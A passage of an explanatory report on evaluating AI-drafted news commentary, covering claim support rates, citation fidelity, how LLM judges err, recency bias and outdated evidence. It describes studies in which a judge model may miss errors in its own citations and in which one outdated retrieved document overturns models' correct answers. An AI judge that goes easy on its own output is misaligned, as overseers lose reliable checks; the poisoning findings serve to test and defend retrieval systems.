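| Supported claims per 100 words | 0.53 | 2.00 | 0.27 |

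Retrieval raises the column's support rate from 50% to 75%, but it also raises the number of unsupported claims from four to five. A newspaper that prints the retrieval draft unchanged will therefore publish one more unsupported claim. If an editor first deletes every unsupported claim, 15 supported claims remain in the retrieval draft and four in the other.

The vague draft has the highest support rate but the least evidence. Ranking drafts by support rate alone would reward a model for making almost no factual claims. Ranking them by the number of supported claims has the opposite problem, because a draft could rank first just by listing 30 correct facts about Calder's roads.

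SAFE's developers proposed a measure that combines the two. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported facts that a reader would want, and calculates recall as the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the support rate and this recall:

score = 2 × support rate × recall ÷ (support rate + recall)

With *K* set at 15, the retrieval draft scores 0.86, the no-retrieval draft 0.35 and the vague draft 0.24. The order now makes sense, but the gaps between the scores depend on *K*, and nobody knows how many facts a column should contain. The counts in the table are easier for an editor to interpret.

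The two citation measures can differ from the support rate. Suppose the retrieval draft has 18 citations, and 12 of them support the claims they accompany, covering 11 different claims. Citation precision is 12 ÷ 18, or 67%, and coverage is 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. The checker found support for four more claims in sources that the draft doesn't cite, so readers can't confirm those claims by following its links.

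The support rate for a set of drafts depends on whether the evaluator averages the drafts' rates or pools their claims. If one draft has 15 of 20 claims supported and another has two of two, the average of their rates is 87.5%, but the pooled rate is 17 of 22, or 77%. Averaging the rates gives the draft with two claims as much weight as the draft with 20. A draft with no checkable claims has no rate, so readers won't know it was left out of the average unless the evaluator reports it.

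Under the plan for 60 events, fact-checkers would examine up to ten randomly chosen claims per draft. They would still need to list all the claims, because the number of supported claims is estimated by multiplying the estimated support rate by the total number of claims.

### Support in the passages and truth in the world

A retrieval draft has two possible reference points. The checker can compare it with the passages that the model received, which shows whether the model used its material faithfully. Or the checker can compare it with independent sources, which gives better evidence of whether the claims are true. For the 20 claims in the retrieval draft, the results might look like this:

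| | Independent sources support it | Independent sources don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages support it | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Passages don't | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The passages support 17 of the 20 claims, or 85%. Independent sources don't support three of those 17, perhaps because the passages were wrong. If so, the errors are in the evidence store, and better writing instructions wouldn't fix them. Independent sources also support one claim that the passages don't, so the model probably learned it in training or guessed correctly.

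The no-retrieval draft has no passages of its own, and checking it against those fetched for the retrieval draft would fail any true claim they don't mention. If only one of its four supported claims appears in those passages, its support rate falls from 50% to 12.5%. Compared with the retrieval draft's 85%, retrieval would then appear to add 72.5 percentage points, although the gap measured against independent sources is 25.

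Both drafts therefore need checking against the same independent source set. For Calder, the set could include the transit agency's passenger counts, council minutes, the budget itself and a web search with fixed limits. Evaluators should choose these sources before reading any draft. The set can overlap with the store, but a second newspaper story repeating the same press release adds no independent confirmation.

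### Citations that arrive after the claim

Many systems write the text first and then look for a source that matches each claim, although a citation suggests that the writer read the source before writing the sentence. Schreieder and colleagues classify 18% of the methods that use outside sources as finding them after writing, and 58% as retrieving them before.

Searching for a source after writing a claim can produce a correct citation, and the order makes no difference to a reader who only wants to confirm the 18% figure. But this kind of search favors sources that agree with the claim. If the model misremembered the figure and an old blog post has the same error, the search may return the post and leave out the agency's table. The source may also match the claim only loosely. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested a method that matched citations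 to the closest passages after the model had written its answer. The method identified the evidence better than the baseline, but its citations were less close in meaning to the claims.

For a retrieval ablation, it matters more whether the claim or the source came first. If the model learned the figure in training and only attached a link to it, retrieval made the column easier to check but didn't supply the evidence. This is hard to tell from the finished text, as in Xinyu's printed example, where the population figures had no visible source in the reference passages.

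Two tests can help. One is to see whether 18% also turns up in no-retrieval drafts about the same event. The other is to change the figure in the passage to 23% and generate the draft again. A model that writes from the passage will switch to 23%, whereas a model that writes from memory may print 18% and cite the altered passage for it. (These altered drafts have to stay out of the main comparison, and well away from the newspaper.)

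### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Checking 2,400 claims by hand takes 200 hours, so most newsrooms will want a program to do part of the work. An LLM judge is much more likely to be right when it receives the source along with the claim, but it can still accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones.

Some judges are too lenient. *GroundedGEO* (2026) tested one that accepted a substantial share of unsupported claims even though it was given the evidence.

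*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied leniency toward claims that overstate their sources, which matters a great deal for commentary because columnists like strong statements. In each of the paper's 198 pairs of claims, both claims concern the same cited passage, but the passage warrants only one of them and the other goes slightly too far. One passage says that Ebola's reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects, typically lies between 1.5 and 2.0, and the stronger claim puts it at 2.0. Another passage says that men "may have been" more susceptible to a plague, and the stronger claim drops the "may".

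Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) labelled each claim. With an ordinary prompt asking whether the source supports the claim, they failed to score the warranted version higher in 47.2% of cases. When the prompt asked whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. The improvement did not depend on listing the kinds of overstatement, so a short instruction about the strength of the evidence may be enough.

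The 47.2% counts ties as failures, even when a judge rejects both claims, so it is not the share of overstatements that the judges accepted. Ties are common because the judges have only a few labels to choose from. Wang and colleagues also chose passages that were easy to overstate, so the rate in ordinary columns could be lower. Still, the result suggests that a general question about support misses many claims that are on topic but too strongly worded. The judges had more trouble with changes to numbers, dates and degrees of certainty than with a shift from correlation to cause.

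Other judges are too strict. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o assess the citations that computer scientists had chosen for sentences in their own papers. GPT-4o recognised only 16% to 17% of the correct citations when given the abstract of the cited work, and 36% to 38% when given the full text. It sometimes rejected a citation because of small differences in terminology. GPT-4o is an old model now, but newer judges will probably also miss support when they see only part of a source, because the supporting passage may be in the part they don't see.

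That casts doubt on some alarming figures in *OpenBioRQ* (2026). Among citations that led to a real biomedical paper, the share that fully supported the claim was 4.1% for GLM-5.1, 29.8% for Qwen3.6 and 41.2% for DeepSeek-V4. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so these shares are probably too low. When GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both acted as judges, GLM-5.1 found more wrong papers among the other two models' citations, but fewer among its own. GLM-5.1 had only 97 such citations, so this could be chance, but a newsroom can easily avoid the risk of a model missing its own errors by checking drafts with a different model from the one that wrote them.

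A judge's final label can also contradict its reasoning. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes five claims that the judge labeled "supported" even though its reasoning had concluded they were false. Two of the five contained a negation, which columnists often use ("it is simply not true that..."). A program can catch some of these contradictions by comparing the label with the reasoning, then send them to a person.

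The judges that agree best with people had detailed definitions and the content of the source. *LegalCiteTrust* reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert. However, kappa doesn't show whether the remaining errors are lenient or strict, which matters when comparing drafts. A strict judge rejects more supported claims in a draft that has many of them, so it tends to understate the benefit of retrieval, while a lenient judge counts invented claims as supported.

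Adding more LLM judges is a weak remedy. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that LLM judges disagreed about whether citations support their claims, and argues that a majority vote still doesn't provide a correct answer to measure them against. Human labels can provide that answer. A newsroom could have two people label 200 claims from its own columns, then measure what share of supported claims the program rejects and what share of unsupported ones it accepts. It can use those two rates to correct the program's totals.

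### Citation failures in search-enabled models

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of citations in working systems. They took 11,200 questions from 28 expert communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put them to ten models from five companies, all with web search. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini compare each citing sentence with its source on a five-level scale. On samples of 200, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 across the study's five labelling tasks.

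Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed on fidelity, meaning the answer distorted the source or made a claim the source didn't contain. This rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. Suitability had a separate failure rate of 27.1%, which covered cases such as a model citing a personal blog on a medical question.

Models that did well on source suitability often did badly on fidelity, and vice versa. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku had the lowest fidelity failure rate, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. A newsroom that used only one of these measures would prefer a different model depending on which it chose.

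Seo and colleagues also report that up to 96% of users meet at least one misleading citation (elsewhere in the paper, up to 90%). This is much higher than 30.6% mostly because each response contains several citations. Their sample has about seven checkable citations per response, and if each had an independent 30.6% chance of failing on fidelity, 1 − 0.694⁷, or 92%, of responses would contain at least one failure. The share of columns with at least one unsupported claim will likewise rise with the number of claims, so it is a poor way to compare a detailed draft with a vague one.

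The researchers could retrieve the pages for only 63.2% of the citations, and the missing ones were mostly from forums and similar sites, so they call their failure rates lower bounds. That seems right for the suitability of sources, but forum posts aren't obviously easier to misquote than other pages. Some apparent fabrications may also result from downloads that missed part of a page. The questions came from fields such as medicine, law and programming, so the rates for columns about the news could be higher or lower.

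### Retrieval in academic reviews

There is little claim-level evidence on retrieval in opinion articles, but peer reviews are related, since the reviewer judges a paper and gives reasons. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PeerCheck*, had language models review papers from machine-learning conferences with and without retrieval. For 40 papers, they extracted ten claims from each review and labelled them supported, unsupported or not verifiable. They did this for four prompts: an ordinary one, a revised one with detailed guidance, and two that added keywords and sample sentences to the revised prompt.

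Chen and colleagues list the rates of unsupported and unverifiable claims. Subtracting both from 100% gives the share of supported claims, and the last two columns leave out the unverifiable ones:

| Prompt | Supported, all claims: no retrieval | Retrieval | Supported, verifiable claims only: no retrieval | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% | 47% | 70% | 72% |
| Revised | 63% | 60% | 78% | 79% |
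| With keywords | 70% | 64% | 86% | 83% |
| With keywords and samples | 71% | 69% | 84% | 86% |

Retrieval lowers the supported share under all four prompts if unverifiable claims count against the review, and raises it under three of the four if they don't. With 400 claims per cell, most of these differences are too small to rule out chance, but the reversal shows why an evaluator should decide how to treat unverifiable claims before seeing the results.

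The choice of prompt made a much larger difference than retrieval did. This is less surprising given that the system retrieved human-written reviews of other papers, which could show the model what a good review looks like but held no direct evidence about the paper under review. The design is closer to the condition with irrelevant passages than to a search for evidence on bus fares, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a news database.

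Another of their experiments, which compared four prompts, is directly relevant to the vague draft. Without retrieval, the more specific a prompt's reviews were, the lower they scored for faithfulness, the degree to which evidence supported their claims. The least specific reviews scored 7.2 for specificity and 0.77 for faithfulness, while the most specific scored 47.4 and 0.50. This pattern was much weaker with retrieval.

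### Checking by journalists

Journalists can check an article against its sources without splitting it into claims. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

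The journalists rated accuracy and sourcing separately. They found significant problems with accuracy in 20% of answers and with sourcing in 31%, and 45% had a significant problem of some kind. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, as 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with an average of 18% for the other three assistants.

Several failures can occur in one answer. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France segment, presented it as news, and added words to a quotation from it. The answer linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information, but a program that only tested whether the link worked would have passed the answer.

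The assistants did worst on the kind of question that opinion articles address. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

Rating whole answers is quicker than checking each claim, and it can reveal missing context even when every claim is supported. But it doesn't show how many claims an answer contains. The study also didn't test answers written without search, so it can't show what retrieval contributed.

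The models have changed since, and the results may have too. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's project page, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the October 2025 figures.

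## Measuring how current a column's evidence is

A fact-checker who finds Calder's 18% figure in its source will mark the claim as supported, but the source doesn't show that the passengers came back a year later. Finding outdated evidence takes a separate check, and the evaluator first has to decide what "timely" means.

### Three meanings of timeliness

A timeliness score could describe whether the event is recent, whether the evidence is recent, or whether the evidence still holds.

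Suppose the Calder column appears on November 20, 2026, a week after the council published its budget. Every draft is then about a week-old event, whatever evidence it contains. A rater who rewards a fresh topic will score all the drafts highly, which leaves little room for better evidence to raise the score. This may be part of why Xinyu scored so well for timeliness without its store.

Evidence can hold for years or go out of date within a month. A 2018 court ruling that Calder's council must consult residents before raising fares binds the council until a higher court overturns it or the law changes. But if the draft budget in October proposed a new single fare of £2.80 and the final budget in November set it at £3, a column that gives £2.80 relies on a figure that is only a month old and already wrong.

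Evidence can also become outdated in a single day. The US Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* set the test for restrictions on abortion, and a columnist could rely on it until the Court overruled it on June 24, 2022. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes a sample answer that describes the *Casey* test accurately but wrongly says that it still applies in 2026. A checker who only compared that description with the ruling would miss the error.

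### Four measures for one column

The calculation starts with a list of the column's evidence. Here are five items from the Calder column, which a model with a knowledge cutoff in January 2026 has drafted:

| Evidence | Date | Age in days | After the cutoff | Superseded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's forecast of income from the new fares | November 17, 2026 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Survey of bus passengers | November 4, 2026 | 16 | Yes | No |
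| Passenger group's report of the 18% loss | May 21, 2026 | 183 | Yes | Yes |
| Council's promise to cut traffic | November 20, 2024 | 730 | No | No |
| Court ruling on consultation | November 20, 2018 | 2,922 | No | No |

Four measures summarise the table:

- **Age** = date the column appears − date of the evidence
- **Median age** = the middle age when the items are in order
- **Post-cutoff share** = items dated after the model's knowledge cutoff ÷ all dated items
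- **Superseded share** = items superseded by the day the column appears ÷ items whose status the checker could establish

The median age is 183 days. The mean is (3 + 16 + 183 + 730 + 2,922) ÷ 5, or about 771 days, which is higher than four of the five ages because the ruling is so old. If the ruling were 20 years older, the mean would rise to about 2,232 days and the median would stay at 183.

The post-cutoff share is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The model can't have learned those three items in training, so they must have come from the prompt or retrieval, unless the model guessed. This makes the measure useful in a retrieval ablation. A draft written without retrieval should score close to zero once the checker excludes everything in the event description. A higher score may mean someone left a search tool on.

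The superseded share is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. An item counts as superseded if a later source had replaced, revised or reversed it by publication day and the column still relies on it as current. If the column had presented the 18% figure as history and then described the recovery, its superseded share would be zero.

The superseded share is the only one of the four measures that counts faults. A worthless column built from this week's press releases could have a median evidence age of three days, and a good column about constitutional law might have one of ten years. Ages are therefore comparable only between drafts about the same event. They should be reported with the number of dated items, because a vague draft with one dated source can have a very low median age.

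For statistics published on a schedule, the number of newer editions is often easier to interpret than the figure's age. A two-year-old census figure may be the latest, but a two-year-old monthly unemployment rate is about 24 editions behind. The population figure in Xinyu's long-term care example was probably four annual counts behind.

### Which date to use

A single piece of evidence can have several dates. The passenger group published its report in May 2026, but its 18% figure is for 2024. The item is 183 days old when measured from publication and 689 days old when measured from the end of 2024. If the other four dates stay the same, using the earlier date raises the column's median age to 689 days and lowers its post-cutoff share to 40%.

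The best date depends on the kind of evidence:

- For a statistic, use the end of the period that the data cover.
- For a survey, use the last day of interviews.
- For a quotation or an incident, use the day it happened.
- For a law or ruling, use the day it took effect, and check separately whether it is still in force.

The publication date is also worth recording because it shows whether a columnist could have had the evidence. The count for 2025 covers a period that ended on December 31, but if the transit agency released it in February 2026, a column from January 2026 isn't at fault for omitting it.

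The date printed on a web page is a weak guide to how current its evidence is. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most page updates are minor edits, such as typo fixes, that change the date but not the substance. A checker who relies on the "last updated" date may therefore record an article from 2019 as a week old.

When a page has no date, the checker can often set limits on its age. If a page quotes a council meeting of February 10, 2025, and a web archive first saved it on May 30, 2026, it can't be older than the meeting or newer than the archived copy. On November 20, 2026, it is between 174 and 648 days old. If this page were the passenger group's report, the column's median age would have the same range, and the evaluator should report that range. An item without usable limits stays out of the median, because a guessed date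 or the day someone downloaded the page would make poorly documented evidence look fresh. The evaluator also reports the share of undated items.

A program can extract most of these dates, as long as it also copies the text where it found each one so that a person can check the date.

### What a judge can't know about the present

Suppose the LLM judge's training data also end in January 2026. In February, Calder's transit agency reports that passengers have returned. The judge has no information about that report, so when it evaluates a November column that cites the 18% figure, it may treat the figure as the latest one. It may also lack the current date and evaluate the column as if little time had passed since its training. An evaluator can try to fix this by adding the date to the prompt, letting the judge search, giving it dated sources or having people judge the column instead.

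**The current date.** Adding the date helps only with information that the model already has, and the position of the date matters. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) studied Vietnam's reform of July 1, 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 of 67 models knew about the reform. But when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those models gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date from after the reform to the question raised the figure to as much as 100%.

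Phan and Nguyen then compared where to put the date, in single runs on 80 addresses. One option was to put the day's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

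The result suggests writing "as of November 20, 2026" into the judge's question about each piece of evidence, although these models were answering questions rather than grading articles. Phan and Nguyen review earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, adding a one-line date corrected 61% to 81% of the cases in which a model had preferred a former office holder to the current one. In another, adding the date and the model's cutoff mostly brought small gains. None of these methods could give a judge information about a release published after its training.

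The date in the prompt also has to be the same for every draft. Many models' software inserts the day's date automatically. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found that this date can change results even on tests unrelated to time. They ran six openly available models on four sets of general questions and tasks, changing only the date. When they switched from one date to another between 2024 and 2026, a median of 6.6% of items changed between correct and incorrect. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%, about as many as a routine change in the number of questions processed at once. Average accuracy moved by only about two percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out.

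Zahran and colleagues also found that the date altered LLM judges' verdicts, and that none of eleven widely used evaluation programs holds it constant by default. If a newsroom scores its retrieval drafts on Monday and the others on Tuesday, some verdicts may differ only because the date changed. The easiest precaution is to set the date to the column's publication day for every draft about that event, and record it.

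A judge with a search tool can find the February release. It needs to check whether a later source replaces the one in the column, so "Calder bus passengers latest annual count" is a better query than "Calder bus passengers fell 18%", which will mostly return pages that repeat the figure.

The search also needs an end date, or the judge will fault a column for missing information that came out later. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) includes questions about legislative amendments made after a model's knowledge cutoff, which the model can answer only with access to later updates. Other questions require an older version of the law even though the newest one is available. Similarly, a column about a decision the council made in 2023 may need the rules that applied that year.

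### The pull of a recent label

A judge given the date of each source can treat the date itself as a sign of quality, without checking whether the evidence still holds.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this with false labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. Six LLM judges picked the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. In one run, a note after the texts labelled the first as recent, from 2025, and the second as from 1950. In the other, the researchers swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

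The size of the shift is the difference between the two runs. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled 1950. The shift is 72 − 42 = 30 percentage points, so the labels must have changed the verdict in at least 30 of the 100 pairs.

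In the larger study, the shift on creative writing ranged from 9 to 71 points, always in favour of the 2025 label:

| Judge | Shift on stories, in points | Reasons that mentioned the date, stories | Reasons that mentioned the date, factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 31 | 0% | 46% |
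| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 0% |

The results on stories are the clearest evidence of bias, because a story's date doesn't make it better or worse. On factual questions, a judge that can't verify two explanations of how vaccines work might sensibly choose the one from 2025. Marioriyad and colleagues count any shift as a fault, which seems too strict for the factual set.

The judges' written reasons are a poor way to detect the problem. Three of the six judges never mentioned the date, and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly ever did. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it on factual questions, but their verdicts there still shifted by 37 and 32 points. When the judges chose between stories, their explanations showed almost no sign of the labels.

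These are older models, and a gap of 75 years is far larger than the gaps between sources in a column. The effect could be much smaller when comparing a label from May with one from November.

Fang and colleagues found the same preference in models that rank search results. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then gave the passages invented publication dates, from 1926 for first place, 1927 for second, and so on up to 2025 for last. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. Each year equals one place, so even in the largest shift, the new top ten came from about five places lower on average. Individual passages moved much further, by up to 95 places.

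A second test used pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. Fang and colleagues gave the passage that a model had preferred a date of 1980 and the other a date of 2025, which reversed up to 25% of the preferences on average.

A judge that grades the quality of evidence should therefore not see dates, unless the date is part of the argument. In a separate step, a program subtracts dates to get the ages, and a person or a second judge checks for newer sources to get the superseded share. To measure how much a particular judge favours recent labels, an evaluator can use realistic gaps of a few months and swap the dates on pairs of columns, as Marioriyad and colleagues did.

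### Human raters and missing dates

Few people would know Calder's latest passenger count without looking it up, even though people don't have a knowledge cutoff. People also disagree with LLM judges about what counts as recent.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, built a system that screens the sources and reports of AI research assistants. To test its judge, they asked 11 doctoral students in computer science to rate 30 references from 1 to 5, and compared the averages:

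| | LLM judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.65 | 3.07 | 0.58 |
| Authority | 4.26 | 3.65 | 0.61 |
| Timeliness | 4.15 | 3.40 | 0.75 |

The gap was widest for timeliness. Huang and colleagues explain that the students had trouble rating some references because they had no clear publication date, while the judge could infer a date from the text and from its training.

That explanation is plausible, but the judge gave higher ratings on everything. The gap for timeliness is only 0.14 points wider than the gap for authority, a very small difference with 30 references. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare either set of ratings with the true dates, so we can't tell whether the judge's inferences were right or it gave high marks to pages whose age it couldn't determine.

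A sample log gives some reason to doubt the timeliness scores. The judge noted that it could read only a cookie notice on one web page, yet it gave the page 3 out of 5 for timeliness. The page's title contained "2025". The rating instructions reserve a 5 for sources that are fully up to date "with latest research/data", but the prompt has no field for the current date and no "can't tell" option.

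Both kinds of rater would produce more useful results if they had to write down the date they found, where they found it, and the newest competing source. They should be allowed to answer "can't tell." The evaluator can then calculate the evidence's age and see whether raters disagree about the date or about how old is too old.

### Forty-eight replaced standards

Measuring the superseded share requires noticing when a newer source has replaced an older one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can do this, using RFCs, the numbered documents that set out the internet's technical standards and practices. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so it provided a reliable answer key without human labelling.

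They selected 48 RFCs that a single later RFC had replaced. Some documents had lasted for years, but RFC 6312, on mobile networks, came out in July 2011 and its replacement followed in August. Each test question asked which document specified a topic as of a certain date, and the judge had to assess an answer that cited one RFC. For each replacement, Shah and colleagues wrote a wrong answer and three correct ones:

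- The **fault** cites the old RFC after its replacement came out.
- The **control** cites the new RFC on the same date.
- The **date control** cites the old RFC on a date before the new one existed.
- The **decoy** comes from a different pair, in which a newer RFC adds to an older one without replacing it. The answer cites the older RFC, which is still in force.

The correct answers show when a judge is relying on a shortcut. A judge that rejects anything old will catch every fault but also reject the date controls. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls. A judge that rejects an answer whenever a newer document on the same subject exists will reject the decoys.

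The judge received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but the summaries left out any sentence that stated the replacement. In some conditions, it also received a line from a record of replacements that gave the status of the cited RFC. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. This rule prevents credit for unrelated complaints, which were common. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised something in 19 of the 48 controls, but never claimed that the cited document was out of date.

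With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looked up the RFC in the record would have caught all of them.

Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". The judges still had both documents in front of them. These are the numbers they caught out of those 24:

| Judge | Documents alone | With "in force" | With "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
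|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini fell from 23 to 1. In most of the missed cases, the judge approved the answer without raising any problem. Removing a different random half of the replacements gave the same pattern, with Gemini falling from 22 to 4.

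The judges missed far more with the line "no replacement recorded" than they did from the documents alone, even though the line is true. So the extra misses don't depend on a false statement in the record.

The prompt may partly explain why the judges relied on the line. It presented the line as the result of a record lookup and did not mention that entries might be missing, so a person might have trusted it too. The correct record also reduced wrong rejections. With the documents alone, the judges wrongly rejected between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys. With the correct record, three of them rejected none and Claude rejected 4.

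Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back the false alarms. GPT-5.5 again rejected 8 decoys, as many as without a record. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges went back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record. When Shah and colleagues also let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, while the others rarely or never did. Some of Gemini's failures to report a problem therefore came from the reply format, although it still didn't identify any of the 24 documents as replaced.

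Even the good results from the documents alone may not carry over to news. A replacement RFC often repeats its predecessor's title and much of its summary, and the judges seem to have used that resemblance. Claude caught 30 of 33 faults when the two titles were nearly identical and 7 of 15 when they differed. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 and 2 of the 15. A news story about Calder's recovering buses may look nothing like last year's story about their decline.

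### Adapting the test to a column's statistics

A newsroom can build the same test from statistics published on a schedule, because the release dates show which figure was the latest on any day. Suppose Calder's transit agency reported in February 2025 that passenger numbers for 2024 were 18% below their level before the fare rise. In February 2026, it reported that the numbers for 2025 were 2% above that level.

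| | Date of the column | Claim | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | November 20, 2026 | "The latest annual count puts bus passengers 18% below their level before the fare rise." | No |
| Control | November 20, 2026 | "The latest annual count puts bus passengers 2% above their level before the fare rise." | Yes |
| Date control | November 20, 2025 | "The latest annual count puts bus passengers 18% below their level before the fare rise." | Yes |
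| Decoy | November 20, 2026 | "At the last census, in 2021, 40% of Calder's households had no car." | Yes |

The judge also receives a decoy, a 2024 council report that breaks the census figure down by district. The report is newer and on the same subject, but it doesn't replace the census.

The evaluator repeats this for a few dozen statistics and puts each claim into a short paragraph of commentary. The judge sees both releases, with no sentence stating that one replaces the other, and the evaluator counts a catch only when the judge flags that a newer figure exists. Running the test with no record, a complete record and a record missing half its entries will show whether the judge uses the sources or copies the record. Results for pairs with similar headlines are also worth reporting separately from results for pairs with different headlines.

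Statistics raise problems that RFCs don't, because an agency may revise a figure without announcing it or change its method so that the new count can't be compared with the old one. An editor should settle such cases before the test or leave them out.

The results for complete records also suggest a cheaper way to check routine figures. If the newsroom keeps a table of the latest release for each statistic, a program can compare every figure in a column with it, without a judge. People or a judge with search can then concentrate on the evidence that the table doesn't cover. The table also needs regular checks, because Shah and colleagues removed entries at random, whereas real records tend to miss the most recent changes, which a column about this week's news is most likely to need.

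## How old, one-sided or weak sources in the store affect a draft

Retrieval can make a column worse than the model would have written without it. Suppose a model with a knowledge cutoff in June 2026 learned in training that Calder's bus passengers had returned. If the search returns only last year's story about the 18% loss, the model may use the older figure. The retrieved passages can also be current but all favour the column's argument, or they can repeat a mistake from an unreliable website. An evaluator can test for each failure by changing the contents of the store while keeping the writing model and its instructions fixed.

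### What one outdated document can do

For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions about medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had reversed. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. They first asked each model a question without documents. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document, based on an official source that had once been right.

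Under neutral instructions, the document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. These rates are based on 53 and 51 medical questions, respectively, not all 317. On the other three subjects, the rates were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen.

The medical rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. Commentary systems also often encourage the model to rely on the retrieved passages, as Xinyu's prompt did.

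A stronger model can have the same weakness. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, apparently when instructed to follow the document. It abandoned a smaller share in law (12 of 46) and software (2 of 18), though these samples are small.

When Ahmed and colleagues supplied an up-to-date document instead, all six models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. The models followed the document in both cases, so whether retrieval helped or harmed depended largely on the document's age.

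They then tested whether stating the current date would help. For 50 reversals, they showed each model the same old document twice, once with a current date before the change and once with a current date after it. The table gives the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer with the earlier date, minus the share on which it chose that answer with the later date. A perfect score is 100 points.

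| | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores with dates alone are not very surprising, because a document's date doesn't show whether anything has replaced it. A model can work that out only if it already has information about the change. Once the prompt specified when the old evidence stopped applying, the two large models were almost always right, while the small ones improved much less.

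A model may recognise that evidence is old and still use it. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also wrongly gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. It still abandoned 35 of 53 correct answers when told to follow the outdated document.

### Why search returns outdated passages

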